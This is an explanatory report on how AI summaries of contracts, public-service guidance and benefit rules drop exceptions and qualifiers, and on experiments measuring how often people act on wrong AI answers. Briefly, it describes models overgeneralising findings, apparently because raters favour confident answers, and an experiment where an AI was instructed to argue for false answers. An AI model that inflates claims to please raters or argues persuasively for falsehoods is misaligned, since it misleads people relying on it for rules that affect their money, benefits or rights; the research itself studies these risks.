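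An invented provision is a right or duty that does not exist. When Which? asked ChatGPT whether travellers need insurance, it said they must have it to visit the Schengen states, the European countries that share a common visa policy. The law requires insurance only for people travelling on a visa, which UK residents don't need. So ChatGPT may have applied a real rule too broadly instead of inventing one, and many apparent inventions could arise in a similar way.

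Finally, a model can apply the right rule to the wrong facts. *A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis* (2026) tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on life insurance contracts. One question concerned a loan under a policy that insures two people jointly. Only one of the contracts was of this type, so the correct answer for all the others was "not applicable". Claude gave that answer, but ChatGPT marked nearly all the contracts as covering the situation, and Gemini marked most of them as excluding it. The models may have found the relevant text, but they seem to have used a different logic to decide whether it applied.

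### Why exceptions go first

A summary keeps the main points of a text and drops less important details. That works for a news story, where a reader who misses a detail still learns what happened. In a rule, an exception looks like a detail because it concerns few people, but for those people it reverses the result. A model that keeps what most readers need will therefore tend to cut exceptions first. Adams compares contracts with software code, where even a small omission can have bad consequences.

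Summaries can also misstate a rule by replacing a defined term with an everyday word. A contract may take a paragraph to define "Deliverables", and an everyday word is easier to read but leaves out the limits in that definition. Legal terms that the contract doesn't define can be just as hard to replace. Arbel and Becher found no good everyday equivalent for "equitable relief", which covers court orders such as injunctions, and GPT-4's simpler version changed the meaning.

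Public guidance also has many conditions. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) point out in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* that a single GOV.UK page can contain several conditional statements, such as one for people under 18 and another for people who are not British citizens, because the page has to serve everyone. An AI giving a short answer has to select among these conditions, and the reader may not have given it the facts it needs to choose.

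### One contract sentence and its summary

In February 2024, Adams took a long sentence from a consultant's contract with AssetMark and asked ChatGPT to summarise it for business people, first with GPT-3.5 and then with GPT-4. The table compares the sentence's six promises with GPT-4's summary, which Adams considered much better than GPT-3.5's.

| Clause | The consultant's promise in the contract | GPT-4's summary | What changed |
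|---|---|---|---|
| (i) | Has authority to sign, to perform and to grant the rights in Section 3(c), without breaching other agreements | Has the legal right to sign and carry out the contract, without breaking other agreements | The reference to Section 3(c) is gone |
| (ii) | Will perform the Services with the care that other professionals use in similar circumstances | Will meet the high standards of the industry | A normal standard reads like a high one |
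| (iii) | Services and Deliverables will materially conform to the Specifications for a year | Work or products will meet the agreed requirements for a year | "Materially" is gone |
| (iv) | To the consultant's knowledge, AssetMark's permitted use of the Indemnified Items won't infringe anyone's rights | Believes that using the work as intended won't violate anyone's rights | "Indemnified Items" and "permitted" are gone |
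| (v) | No pending or threatened litigation would have a material adverse impact on performance | No current or potential legal issues would affect performance | Litigation has become "legal issues", and any effect now counts |
| (vi) | Will use best practices to keep harmful code out of the Services, Deliverables and AssetMark's systems | Will use best practices to keep harmful code out of the work or the client's systems | The defined terms and AssetMark's name are gone |

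Adams points out most of these changes, but not the altered standard of care in clause (ii). In clauses (iii) and (v), the summary drops words that limit the consultant's promises, so the promises look stronger than they are. A manager at AssetMark who read only the summary would expect a remedy for any departure from the specifications in the first year, but the contract promises only that there will be no material departures.

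GPT-3.5 turned clause (iv), a statement about what the consultant knows, into a guarantee. GPT-4 kept the limit by using the word "believes". But when Adams gave GPT-4 the whole contract, its summary had too little detail to be useful, though asking for more might have helped.

The test covers one sentence and two models that newer ones have long since replaced. But Adams's conclusion doesn't depend on the model, because Adams thinks nobody should summarise contracts, by machine or by hand. Adams prefers an outline that lists the key points and leaves the reader to consult the clauses. Adams's own outline of clause (iii) keeps the words "materially conform". An outline like this would suit a company's contracts team, but most shoppers would probably not look up the clause.

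### Early measurements on consumer contracts

Arbel and Becher's 2023 tests on consumer contracts are now dated, but they were among the first to compare summaries with the originals clause by clause. The models, which included ChatGPT and an early version of Claude, cut contracts to about 30% of their length on average. Estimated reading time fell from 20 minutes 45 seconds to 6 minutes 6 seconds. The early Claude model made the text readable for an 11-year-old. Across all the models, though, the reading level fell by only about one and a half school grades, and some models made the text harder to read.

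Arbel and Becher then had GPT-4 simplify individual clauses and checked the results by hand. Most of the simplified versions conveyed the main point. When GPT-4 simplified the Wall Street Journal's arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, it left out the customer's right to complain to state and federal agencies. Its version of an Amazon clause correctly explained that goods belong to the customer once Amazon hands them to the carrier, but few readers would realize from this that they bear the loss if the parcel never arrives.

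### How often summaries drop the limits

Philosopher Uwe Peters and physician Benjamin Chin-Yee measured this loss of limits on a larger scale, in summaries of research. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), they compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted three changes that make a conclusion broader. A finding about the people studied can become a claim about a whole category of people, a past-tense result can become a general truth, and a description can become a recommendation.

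One study reported that the drug dulaglutide, at two specified weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A Llama model from Meta summarised this as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary omitted the doses and the 26-week period, and it called the drug safe although the original conclusion did not mention safety.

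Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 drew a broad conclusion. When the researchers simply asked for a summary, the share of summaries that drew a broad conclusion was as follows.

| Developer | Older model | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo: 50% | ChatGPT-4o: 65%; ChatGPT-4.5: 41% |
| Meta | Llama 2: 51% | Llama 3.3: 89% |
| Anthropic | Claude 2: 19% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 31%; Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 40% |

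Newer models were mostly worse, although the difference between the Claude models' summaries and the abstracts was not statistically significant. For another 100 articles that also had summaries by human experts, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the AI summaries than in the human ones.

The instruction "do not introduce any inaccuracies" roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with the plain request, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with it. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that developers train models to favour confident, widely applicable answers because raters may prefer them.

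These rates don't carry over directly to rules, because some of the changes are to tense and rules are already in the present tense. But leaving out the group a finding applies to is much like leaving out the group a rule applies to, and after this experiment it is doubtful that asking for accuracy is enough to prevent this. The researchers tested the experiment's newest models in March 2025.

### Tests on public services and voting

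The largest test on official rules is CitizenQuery-UK, the benchmark behind the Open Data Institute's warning about uneven answers. Majithia and colleagues used a language model to turn the text of 2,781 GOV.UK pages into 22,066 pairs of questions and reference answers, on subjects from benefits to immigration. They based the style of the questions on real posts in online forums and gave each question an imagined asker with an age, income, education and home nation.

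They tested 11 models on one part of the set, with 7,355 questions for most models and 500 for the four from ChatGPT. The models answered without searching the web. Software then split each answer into single claims, and a small language model checked which of them the reference answer supported. If a reference answer contains *K* facts and a model's answer makes *M* claims, of which *S* have support, then

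precision *P* = *S* / *M*, recall *R* = *S* / *K* (at most 1), and score = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

An answer therefore loses points for both unsupported claims and missing facts. The table gives the scores of five of the models, out of a maximum of 1. The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread.

| Model | Mean | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.18 |
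| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.27 |

ChatGPT 5.2 had a higher median than Claude 4.5 Haiku but a lower mean, so its typical answer was better but its failures were worse or more frequent. As a rough estimate, if all of ChatGPT's good answers scored 0.95 and all its failures scored zero, about 15% of its answers would have to be failures to produce its mean of 0.81. The standard deviation would then be 0.34, close to the measured 0.33. The same calculation for Claude 4.5 Haiku, with good answers at 0.92, gives a failure rate of about 5%.

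An answer can fail in this sense without being bad advice, because the checking model counts only claims that it finds in the reference answer. A correct answer that made different points would score zero. The reference answers may also contain errors, since a language model wrote them and people checked only a sample of 100.

The models almost never declined to answer. When prompts included no examples, the highest refusal rate was 1.4%, and for most models the rate was too low to distinguish from errors in the software that detected refusals. Readers therefore can't tell from a model's response which answers are wrong.

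Majithia and colleagues also gave each model three sample answers in the concise style of GOV.UK. Six of the 11 models then wrote shorter answers, and five of those six scored lower. The drops were small, from less than 0.01 to about 0.05, and the samples may have changed more than the answers' length. Still, designers who want a brief assistant can't assume that shorter answers will keep the most reliable claims.

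A more recent study on US voting rules comes closer to measuring *e*. Dewey Square Group, working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, put real voters' questions to seven chatbots and AI search tools. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises a report by the broadcaster NPR, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in October 2026 were outdated or inaccurate. Errors in 5.9% of answers, fewer than half of the faulty ones, could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

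Claude gave wrong or outdated information in about one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

### Overviews and their sources

In late 2025 and early 2026, the AI company Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews for the New York Times on 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with known answers. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that 85% of the overviews were correct in October, when the Gemini 2 model wrote them, and 91% in February, after Google switched to Gemini 3.

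Oumi also checked whether the sources that Google cited supported every claim in the overview. Of the 1,609 Gemini 3 overviews it could assess, 39% were both correct and fully supported, while another 52% answered the question correctly but contained at least one claim that the cited passages did not support (Webb, 2026, *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*). On 158 questions that Oumi could compare across both models, the share of answers that were correct but not fully supported rose from 37% to 56%.

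An unsupported claim in a summary can still be true, and Google's software may have drawn on text that it didn't cite. But such claims take readers more time and skill to check, because the linked page may not settle the matter.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble real searches. The Decoder adds that SimpleQA's compilers chose questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, which makes the test harder than everyday use. But it is easier than a test on rules in one respect, because each question has a single answer that is correct for everybody. The test would therefore detect an outdated registration fee but not a missing exception.

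### Why an average score says little about *e*

The CitizenQuery formula can give a high score to an answer with a serious error. Suppose the reference answer on a benefit contains ten facts and a chatbot's answer makes ten claims, nine of them supported and one misstating the income limit. The answer scores 0.9, but it is wrong about eligibility for a reader whose income lies between the true limit and the stated one. A chatbot that correctly wrote only "No, you don't qualify" would score 0.18, because it gave one fact out of ten.

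The score also depends on whose questions the test contains. If a rule has ten exceptions, each of which applies to 1% of the people who ask, a summary that gives only the main rule is right for 90% of them. It would score 100% on a test of only ordinary cases, but 9% on a test with one question for the main rule and one for each exception. Neither score gives *e* for the people in the exceptions, all of whom get a wrong answer.

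CitizenQuery-UK contains nine questions for each GOV.UK page, whether the page serves millions of people or a few thousand. Each reference answer comes from a single page, so the test also leaves out people whose answer depends on several pages, and their cases are often the difficult ones.

The argument that errors cluster in unusual cases is stronger than the evidence for it. The joint life policy and the British chatbots that gave one nation's rules for the whole UK are two examples. *INS-ActBench* (Chen, Lin and Xu, 2026) provides broader support, having tested nine models on 12,050 questions from the exams of 16 associations of actuaries, the professionals who calculate insurance risks. The best models did well on standard knowledge but much worse on long insurance cases and on practice that varies between jurisdictions. The voting study is evidence against this pattern, because accuracy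 depended more on the chatbot than on the question.

### What newer models have fixed

Errors about single facts have become rarer. On the 158 questions that Oumi compared, the share of wrong answers fell from 11% to 6% within a few months. Made-up claims also seem to be uncommon in AI summaries of health guidance. NHS Knowledge and Library Services, which supports staff in the English health service, had 13 volunteers compare Google's AI summaries with trusted sources, and they rarely found made-up claims.

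In answers to clinicians' questions, the summaries left out thresholds for action, criteria for referring a patient onwards, and contraindications, the circumstances in which a treatment is unsafe. One tester asked what to do about a son who had been in contact with someone with meningitis. The summary described diagnosis and treatment but not what to do after contact. The volunteers wrote their own questions and the library service gives no error rate, but such omissions are what one would expect if models shorten a text by cutting whatever applies to fewer people.

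Chatbots can now search the web, but they still sometimes give outdated rules. Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026, and its staff marked the answers by hand. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented old information as current or missed changes to a policy or figure. Answers could also differ from day to day, as the NHS volunteers found when they repeated a search, so asking again is not a reliable way to check an answer.

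It is less clear how well newer models handle defined terms, since Adams's example is a single sentence from early 2024. Some of them still have difficulty applying a rule to the right person, as the life insurance test showed in 2026, but Claude's correct answer on the joint policy suggests that this difficulty is not inherent in the technology.

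## How far people follow a wrong summary

A wrong summary does harm only if somebody acts on it, so the next quantity to estimate is *d*, the share of readers given a wrong summary who act on it. People's own accounts suggest that *d* is low. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 people in the United States. Awareness of AI mistakes was high, and many reported checking the output, for example by comparing it with other online sources.

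Experiments are a better guide, because the researchers know which answers are wrong and can count the people who follow them. In most experiments, people followed wrong answers more often than they corrected them. But the tasks were mostly shopping, puzzles, trivia and data entry. No published experiment seems to have planted an error in a summary of a real rule and recorded whether ordinary readers acted on it. The closest is a test of trained caseworkers on the rules for US food benefits.

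### Wrong answers in search

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, asked 90 people in the US who do small paid tasks online to pick vehicles for a delivery business. In each of five tasks, participants compared two SUVs and chose the one with more cargo space relative to its length, with all the rear seats folded down. One group used an ordinary search engine. The other used a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which answered in sentences and gave no sources.

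In the first four tasks, the model was usually right. People using the model and people using ordinary search both chose correctly more than 90% of the time, and those with the model took about half as long. The fifth task included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, for which the model tended to give the cargo space with the seats up. That figure was real but did not meet the condition in the instructions, much as a summary might give a real threshold that applies to other people. On this task, 93% of people using ordinary search chose correctly, compared with 47% of those using the model.

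The logs show that, of the 51 people with the model, all 24 who ended up with a correct answer chose correctly and all 27 who ended up with a wrong answer chose wrongly, so *d* was 100%. None of the 27 went on to ask about a single car or measurement. In terms of the earlier inequality, *e* × *d* was 53% and *u* was 7%, so on this task the model led to more than seven times as many mistakes as ordinary search.

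How people worded their queries seems to have mattered too. Of the 30 who sent only one query, 23 got a wrong answer, and most of these had pasted the question into the search box. The seven who got a correct answer had mostly put the question in their own words. Afterwards, people who used the model rated its results about as reliable as users of ordinary search rated theirs, and they enjoyed the experience more.

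The extreme *d* of 100% comes from 27 people and one pair of cars. The tool gave them no link to click, and they received $4 whatever they chose. The experiment dates from spring 2023, when the public had little experience of AI search.

In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tested marking uncertain measurements in colour. They gave 120 crowdworkers three similar tasks and the same tool, now running on GPT-3, an older model that outputs a probability for each word. One group saw measurements with a probability of 50% or less in red. Another group also saw the remaining measurements in green, and a control group saw plain text. On the third task, which was the difficult one, 26% of the control group chose correctly, compared with 53% of the group with red marks only and 58% of the group with both colours.

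The marks worked because they led people to ask again. In the third task, 31 people in the two groups with colours first asked a question comparing both cars on both measurements, and 15 of them sent a meaningful follow-up query. In the control group, 19 people began with such a question, and at most two of them sent a meaningful follow-up. In the second task, where the first answer was usually right, only five of 24 people followed up, so the colours prompted few needless checks.

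However, the experiment's set-up favoured the colour marks. The researchers made the model err only on the first query of the third task, so anyone who asked again got correct figures. The errors also tended to be measurements to which the model had assigned a low probability. When a model summarises a rule, it may assign a high probability to an outdated fee, and if it omits an exception, there is no text to colour. Even in this favourable set-up, more than 40% of the people who saw colours chose wrongly.

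### Reasoning questions and trivia

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, used questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. The questions test logical reasoning and require no knowledge of law. Each of 80 people answered ten questions with the help of ChatGPT-5's answers, four of which were wrong. The four groups of 20 differed in what they saw beside the AI's answer.

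| Shown beside the AI's answer | Recovery rate for wrong answers | Correct answers accepted | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.5% | 62.5% | 48.5% |
| The probability the AI gave each option | 35.0% | 55.0% | 47.0% |
| An explanation by a human expert | 36.2% | 68.3% | 55.5% |
| An explanation by the AI | 47.5% | 89.2% | 72.5% |

Cohen and colleagues counted a recovery only when someone chose the correct answer. The other 52.5% to 72.5% of cases therefore include people who distrusted the AI but picked a different wrong option, so these figures are upper limits on *d*. No group answered these questions without AI, so it is also unclear how many people would have got them wrong on their own.

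Surprisingly, the AI's explanations helped people catch its errors, perhaps because a written argument gives a careful reader something to find fault with. But in the same researchers' experiment with visual puzzles, people who saw the AI's explanations recovered from only 16.2% of its errors. This was the lowest rate of any group, although the differences between groups could have been due to chance.

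In Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, people solved reasoning problems and could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly made right on some problems and wrong on others. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* gives Shaw's figures for the first study. People who opened the chat followed over 90% of its correct advice and about 80% of its wrong advice. Participants got about 46% of problems right without the chatbot, 71% when it was right and 31% when it was wrong. Across all the studies, the 1,372 participants accepted 73.2% of the wrong answers and overruled 19.7%, according to Kyle Orland's Ars Technica article *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*.

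The gap between 90% and 80% shows how poorly people told good advice from bad. If their only problem were too much trust, a warning might make them more selective, but people who cannot tell the difference will respond to a warning by trusting all advice less.

People with access to AI also become less willing to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the vehicle a character drives, because language models often get these wrong. The AI advice was nearly always wrong, and participants could decline to answer any question.

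In one of the experiments, people without AI declined to answer 17% of the questions and got 28% right. People who could ask the AI declined 1% and got 10% right, and their average confidence was 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for those without it. In the last experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, as a search overview does, the share of questions that people declined fell from 35% to 1%.

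The questions in these experiments were unusually hard for AI, so the results can't show how often its advice is wrong. They do suggest that a wrong summary may keep people from seeking better advice, a harm the inequality leaves out. Someone who is unsure whether they qualify for a benefit may phone a helpline or ask an adviser, but someone who already has an answer has no reason to.

People don't necessarily learn with practice to stop following an AI that is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI that argued for one of the two possible answers. When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, they came round to the AI's view 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the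 time if it had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% for the AI that was always right and 48% for the one that was always wrong.

The researchers had instructed the AI to argue for false answers, so its output was more like a sales pitch than an ordinary summary. But the lesson about feedback matters for summaries of rules, because readers often learn of a mistake only months later, or never.

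### When the source is on the same page

People in these experiments had no independent text to check the AI against. Other researchers have placed AI summaries next to ordinary sources. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results on four debated health issues. Some people saw an AI summary that stressed benefits, some saw one that stressed harms, and a control group saw no summary. The summary appeared either at the top or in the middle of the page.

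Summaries moved people's attitudes towards whichever side they took by about a quarter of a standard deviation. This small shift would put an average person at about the 60th percentile of the group that saw no summary. Summaries that stressed harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, while those that stressed benefits had no clear effect on either. A summary at the top changed attitudes more than one in the middle.

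This experiment shows that a summary can affect people who have ordinary search results on the same page. Summaries that stressed benefits had more influence on people who knew less about the issue, and most readers know little about the rule they are looking up. The experiment gives no value for *d*, because the researchers planted no error and a debated issue has no single correct answer.

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested what happens when a summary contradicts its source. They took Amazon's AI summaries of customer reviews for a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags, and reversed the verdicts by hand so that each summary had a positive and a negative version. For example, they changed praise for a camera's fast autofocus into a complaint that it was slow. The 278 participants imagined buying each product for a friend. They read the seller's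 description, then an AI summary and a set of real reviews in an order that varied between participants, and rated the product on a five-point scale after each step.

The summary moved people's attitudes about 0.9 points in its own direction when it came before the reviews, but only about 0.4 points when it came after them. The reviews had a similar influence whether they came first or second. Negative summaries placed before the reviews had by far the largest effect, about 1.5 points, perhaps because the seller's description left more room for ratings to fall than to rise.

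When the summary and the reviews disagreed, the reviews had more influence. People left their rating unchanged after 46% of the conflicting summaries but only 23% of the conflicting sets of reviews. They also rated the reviews as more helpful throughout, even where the summary had influenced them more. Wang and colleagues call this unrecognised reliance, and it is a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask people about their own checking.

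The result gives some hope that the source text will correct a bad summary. But every participant saw the reviews, whereas in Agarwal and Sen's experiment users opened an outside website after only 28% of searches with an overview. Reviews are also short and written by other shoppers, and readers can easily see when they contradict the summary. A regulation may contradict a summary in a subclause that the reader doesn't understand.

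*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to this situation. The researchers asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The same screen showed the table from the report and the written rules for a correct value, for instance that it must cover the whole company and fall into the right category of emissions. The researchers had written all the supposed AI figures themselves and planted several kinds of error.

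People caught 82% of the errors in which a digit was wrong, and about 77% of those in which the figure came from the wrong year or category, although the correct figure was elsewhere in the table. They caught only 31% of the errors in which a figure broke a written rule, even though they could see both the source and the rules. The 31% may depend on a single table, because only four of the seven scored tables contained an error. In another table, the AI's figure was correct, but people needed to understand a technical distinction to see this, and only 21% accepted it.

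This suggests that a source text helps readers catch errors they can find by comparing it with the summary. An outdated fee is one such error, because the reader only has to find the current fee on the page. A summary that applies a rule to the wrong person is more like the errors that most people in this experiment missed.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the experiment for two other results. People corrected fewer errors when they had to type in the right value, and people with a favourable view of AI missed more errors. But the typing had little effect on overall accuracy, because it also discouraged people from changing correct figures. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did.

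### Willingness to act on legal advice

In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2025) had both ChatGPT and lawyers answer 18 questions about UK traffic, planning and property law, modelled on posts in an online forum. Lay participants rated how confident they would feel acting on each answer, from 1 to 9.

Fifty people who didn't know who had written the answers rated their willingness to act on them, averaging 7.2 for ChatGPT's and 6.7 for the lawyers'. A second experiment with 78 people had a similar result, 7.1 against 6.8. Another 50 people saw a label naming the source and rated the two almost equally, at 7.4 and 7.3, so the label did not make people reluctant to act on ChatGPT's advice.

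One of the questions came from someone whose council had rejected a coloured metal fence. The lawyer explained that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission, and that the council can restrict its material or colour only in special cases, such as a conservation area or a listed building. ChatGPT advised them to comply with the council and did not mention the height rule. A reader who followed that advice might give up a fence they were entitled to build.

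The experiment doesn't measure *d*, because the researchers did not plant errors or report ratings separately for accurate and inaccurate answers, and nobody had to act on the advice. People may be bolder when rating advice than when dealing with a real neighbour. In a third experiment, 110 people could tell ChatGPT's answers from the lawyers' better than chance. But in MIT Media Lab's *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, 300 non-experts could not effectively distinguish AI medical answers from doctors'. The AI answers included some that physicians had rated low in accuracy.

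### Planted errors about benefit rules

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, planted wrong answers about real rules. The participants were 125 caseworkers who help people apply for benefits at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles and had four years' experience on average. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP, the US food benefit programme. The researchers based the questions on common mistakes in real cases, and experts checked the answers.

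One question was whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment from their income. An older client on Social Security could, but a working-age adult without a disability could not. A control group of 31 caseworkers answered without help. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers decided in advance which suggestions would be wrong.

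The table shows the share of correct answers on the 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion. The last column is calculated from these results. If a chatbot is right on a share *p* of questions, and caseworkers' accuracy is *C* with a correct suggestion and *W* with a wrong one, their overall accuracy is *pC* + (1 − *p*)*W*. This equals their accuracy without help, *N*, when *p* = (*N* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*). The chatbot improves their accuracy only if it is right more often than that.

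| Questions | No suggestion (*N*) | Correct suggestion (*C*) | Wrong suggestion (*W*) | Chatbot accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 36% |

On hard questions, even a poor chatbot helps, because caseworkers get few of them right on their own. On easy questions, a chatbot that is right four times out of five slightly lowers their accuracy. The break-even point for easy questions is about 81%, but that figure is rough because only four of the 35 questions were easy. The best model in Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* answers about 77% of SNAP questions correctly, which is well above the break-even point for hard questions and a little below it for easy ones. It would probably do better than its average on easy questions.

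When caseworkers received a wrong suggestion, 81.5% of their answers were wrong, but this is not *d*, because 62% were wrong without any suggestion. Wrong suggestions removed about half of the correct answers that caseworkers would otherwise have given, and 60% on easy questions.

The caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy, which ranged from 53% to 100%. They spent about as long on each question as the control group (a median of 37 seconds, compared with 38), so they don't seem to have used the chatbot's suggestions as a starting point for more careful work.

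The researchers asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, and the rule was not on the screen. At work they could have opened a policy manual. Lay readers would know less than the caseworkers, so they would start with fewer correct answers that a wrong summary could change, but they would also be less able to spot a mistake.

### When people reject correct advice

Caseworkers also ignored correct suggestions. Even when every suggestion was correct, they got only 65% of the hard questions right. Gosciak and colleagues call this the AI underreliance plateau and suspect that a lack of trust causes it. In the law-school admission study, people who accepted all of the AI's answers would have scored 60%. Three of the four groups scored lower, mainly because they rejected many correct answers.

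The earlier comparison of readers with and without summaries assumed that everyone with a correct summary acts on it. An invented example shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose again that 1,000 people need to understand a difficult rule, 10% of summaries are wrong, 80% of people who get a wrong summary follow it, and 30% of people misread the rule when they work it out themselves. As before, 80 people follow a wrong summary.

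If 30% of the 900 people with a correct summary reject it, 81 of those 270 people then misread the rule. Rejecting correct summaries causes about as many mistakes as following wrong ones. Another six people reject a wrong summary but still misread the rule, which brings the total to 167 mistakes. That is fewer than the 300 made without summaries, but about twice as many as in the simple calculation.

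For an easy rule that only 5% of people misread, the same rejections would cause about 14 mistakes. Distrusting summaries therefore leads to more mistakes when the official page is unclear.

### Whether the results apply to rules

The participants in most of these experiments had little to lose, which might make *d* look higher than it is for binding rules. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed studies of automation bias and found that five of the studies that detected it used crowdworkers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. Three studies that gave experts a realistic task found much weaker evidence of bias, and all four studies that found none used experts on tasks that suited them. On this view, many people in experiments follow the machine because they want to finish quickly.

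Experiments that paid people for accuracy give this view some support. When Marcoccia and colleagues paid people ten cents for each correct answer and took away ten cents for each wrong one, people asked the AI for advice less often. In one experiment, their accuracy with the AI rose from 10% to 17%, but people without AI reached 33% with the same incentives. Shaw and Nave also found that wrong advice reduced accuracy despite incentives. Beck and colleagues offered a bonus to the most accurate 10% of participants, and it made no difference.

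Someone with thousands of dollars at stake may well check more carefully than someone who stands to gain ten cents. But Charles Richmond had his pension at stake when he asked the Navy how much he could earn, and he still acted on the answer. More motivation also doesn't help readers who cannot understand the source text. Beck and colleagues suspect that their bonus failed because people were already trying as hard as they could.

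Experience may matter more than money in how far people follow a wrong summary. In Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzles, people who were more confident in their own first answer were less likely to switch to a conflicting AI answer. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the AI was less persuasive when it argued for a false answer than for a true one, but only when people had been very confident at the start. A reader who looks up an unfamiliar rule usually has no first answer to defend, which is a reason to expect a high *d* for rules, whatever the stakes.

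The type of error also differs. Nearly all the experiments planted a wrong fact or answer, which a reader could in principle recognise. The errors in summaries of rules are often omissions, and *An AI-Resilient Text Rendering Technique for Reading and Skimming Documents* (2024) points out that an omission leaves nothing in the summary to notice. For omissions, *d* may therefore be close to 100% among readers who don't open the source text.

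### An experiment with a real rule

Two studies have each tried part of a better experiment. *Translating Legalese* (2023) tested lay readers on real US Supreme Court decisions. People who read AI summaries identified the outcome about 80% of the time, more often than people who read summaries from Justia, a legal information website. But the researchers did not plant errors in either kind of summary. *Traceable Text* (2024) did plant errors, in summaries that 21 people read alongside the source text, but it studied a way of linking phrases to their sources rather than legal rules.

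A suitable rule for a combined experiment would be the British one on repaying the winter heating payment, which depends on whether total taxable income exceeds £35,000. Participants would read about a pensioner with a £33,000 pension and £3,000 in rent, and decide whether that person should set money aside for the repayment. The researchers would randomly assign them to one of four groups:

- The first group would have only the official page, which gives an estimate of *u*.
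- The second would also have a correct summary, which shows how many people reject good advice.
- The third would have a summary with the wrong limit, such as £40,000.
- The fourth would have a summary that gives the correct limit but mentions only pension income, so that the rent seems not to matter.

In the three groups with a summary, half the participants would see the official page beside it and half would see only a link, and the software would record who opened the link. Participants would need to be able to ask a person for help, since many people would do so, and their pay should depend on making the correct decision under the rule. The study should also include a second pensioner with no rental income, so that participants can't succeed by always setting money aside.

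The experiment would have to be larger than most of those described here. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between a *d* of 80% and a *d* of 60%, researchers need about 80 people per group. To distinguish 80% from 70%, they need about 290. They would also have to repeat the test with several rules, because a result from one income limit might depend on how its official page is written.

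The ideal participants would be pensioners deciding about their own money, because they have a real reason to check. But researchers can't ethically let people act on a false statement about their own benefits. Asking participants to decide for an imaginary pensioner, with a cash bonus, is a compromise, and researchers would still have to tell every participant the correct rule before they leave.

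## Whether doctors catch the errors

Doctors often have an answer of their own to compare with a wrong AI summary, while someone looking up an unfamiliar benefit rule rarely does. Doctors also have years of training, are personally responsible for what they prescribe, and can often check the patient's record or a drug reference. If expertise and responsibility protect people from wrong AI output, the effect should be visible in medicine.

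### Which clinical texts are binding

Some clinical texts are binding rules. A hospital's transfusion protocol binds its staff, consent law sets out what a patient must be told before an operation, and an insurer's coverage rules determine whether it pays for a scan. Drug labels bind the manufacturer, but doctors in many countries may depart from them for good reason, unless their hospital has made the label's limits its own policy. Clinical guidelines are usually advice. A diagnosis isn't a rule, because reading a text can't settle whether a particular patient has Lyme disease.

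Most of the trials concern diagnosis. The closest evidence on rules comes from an experiment on prescribing, in which a standard drug reference determined the correct answer to each question, and from tests of models that recommend treatment. None of the trials described here involves consent or coverage rules.

### Before language models

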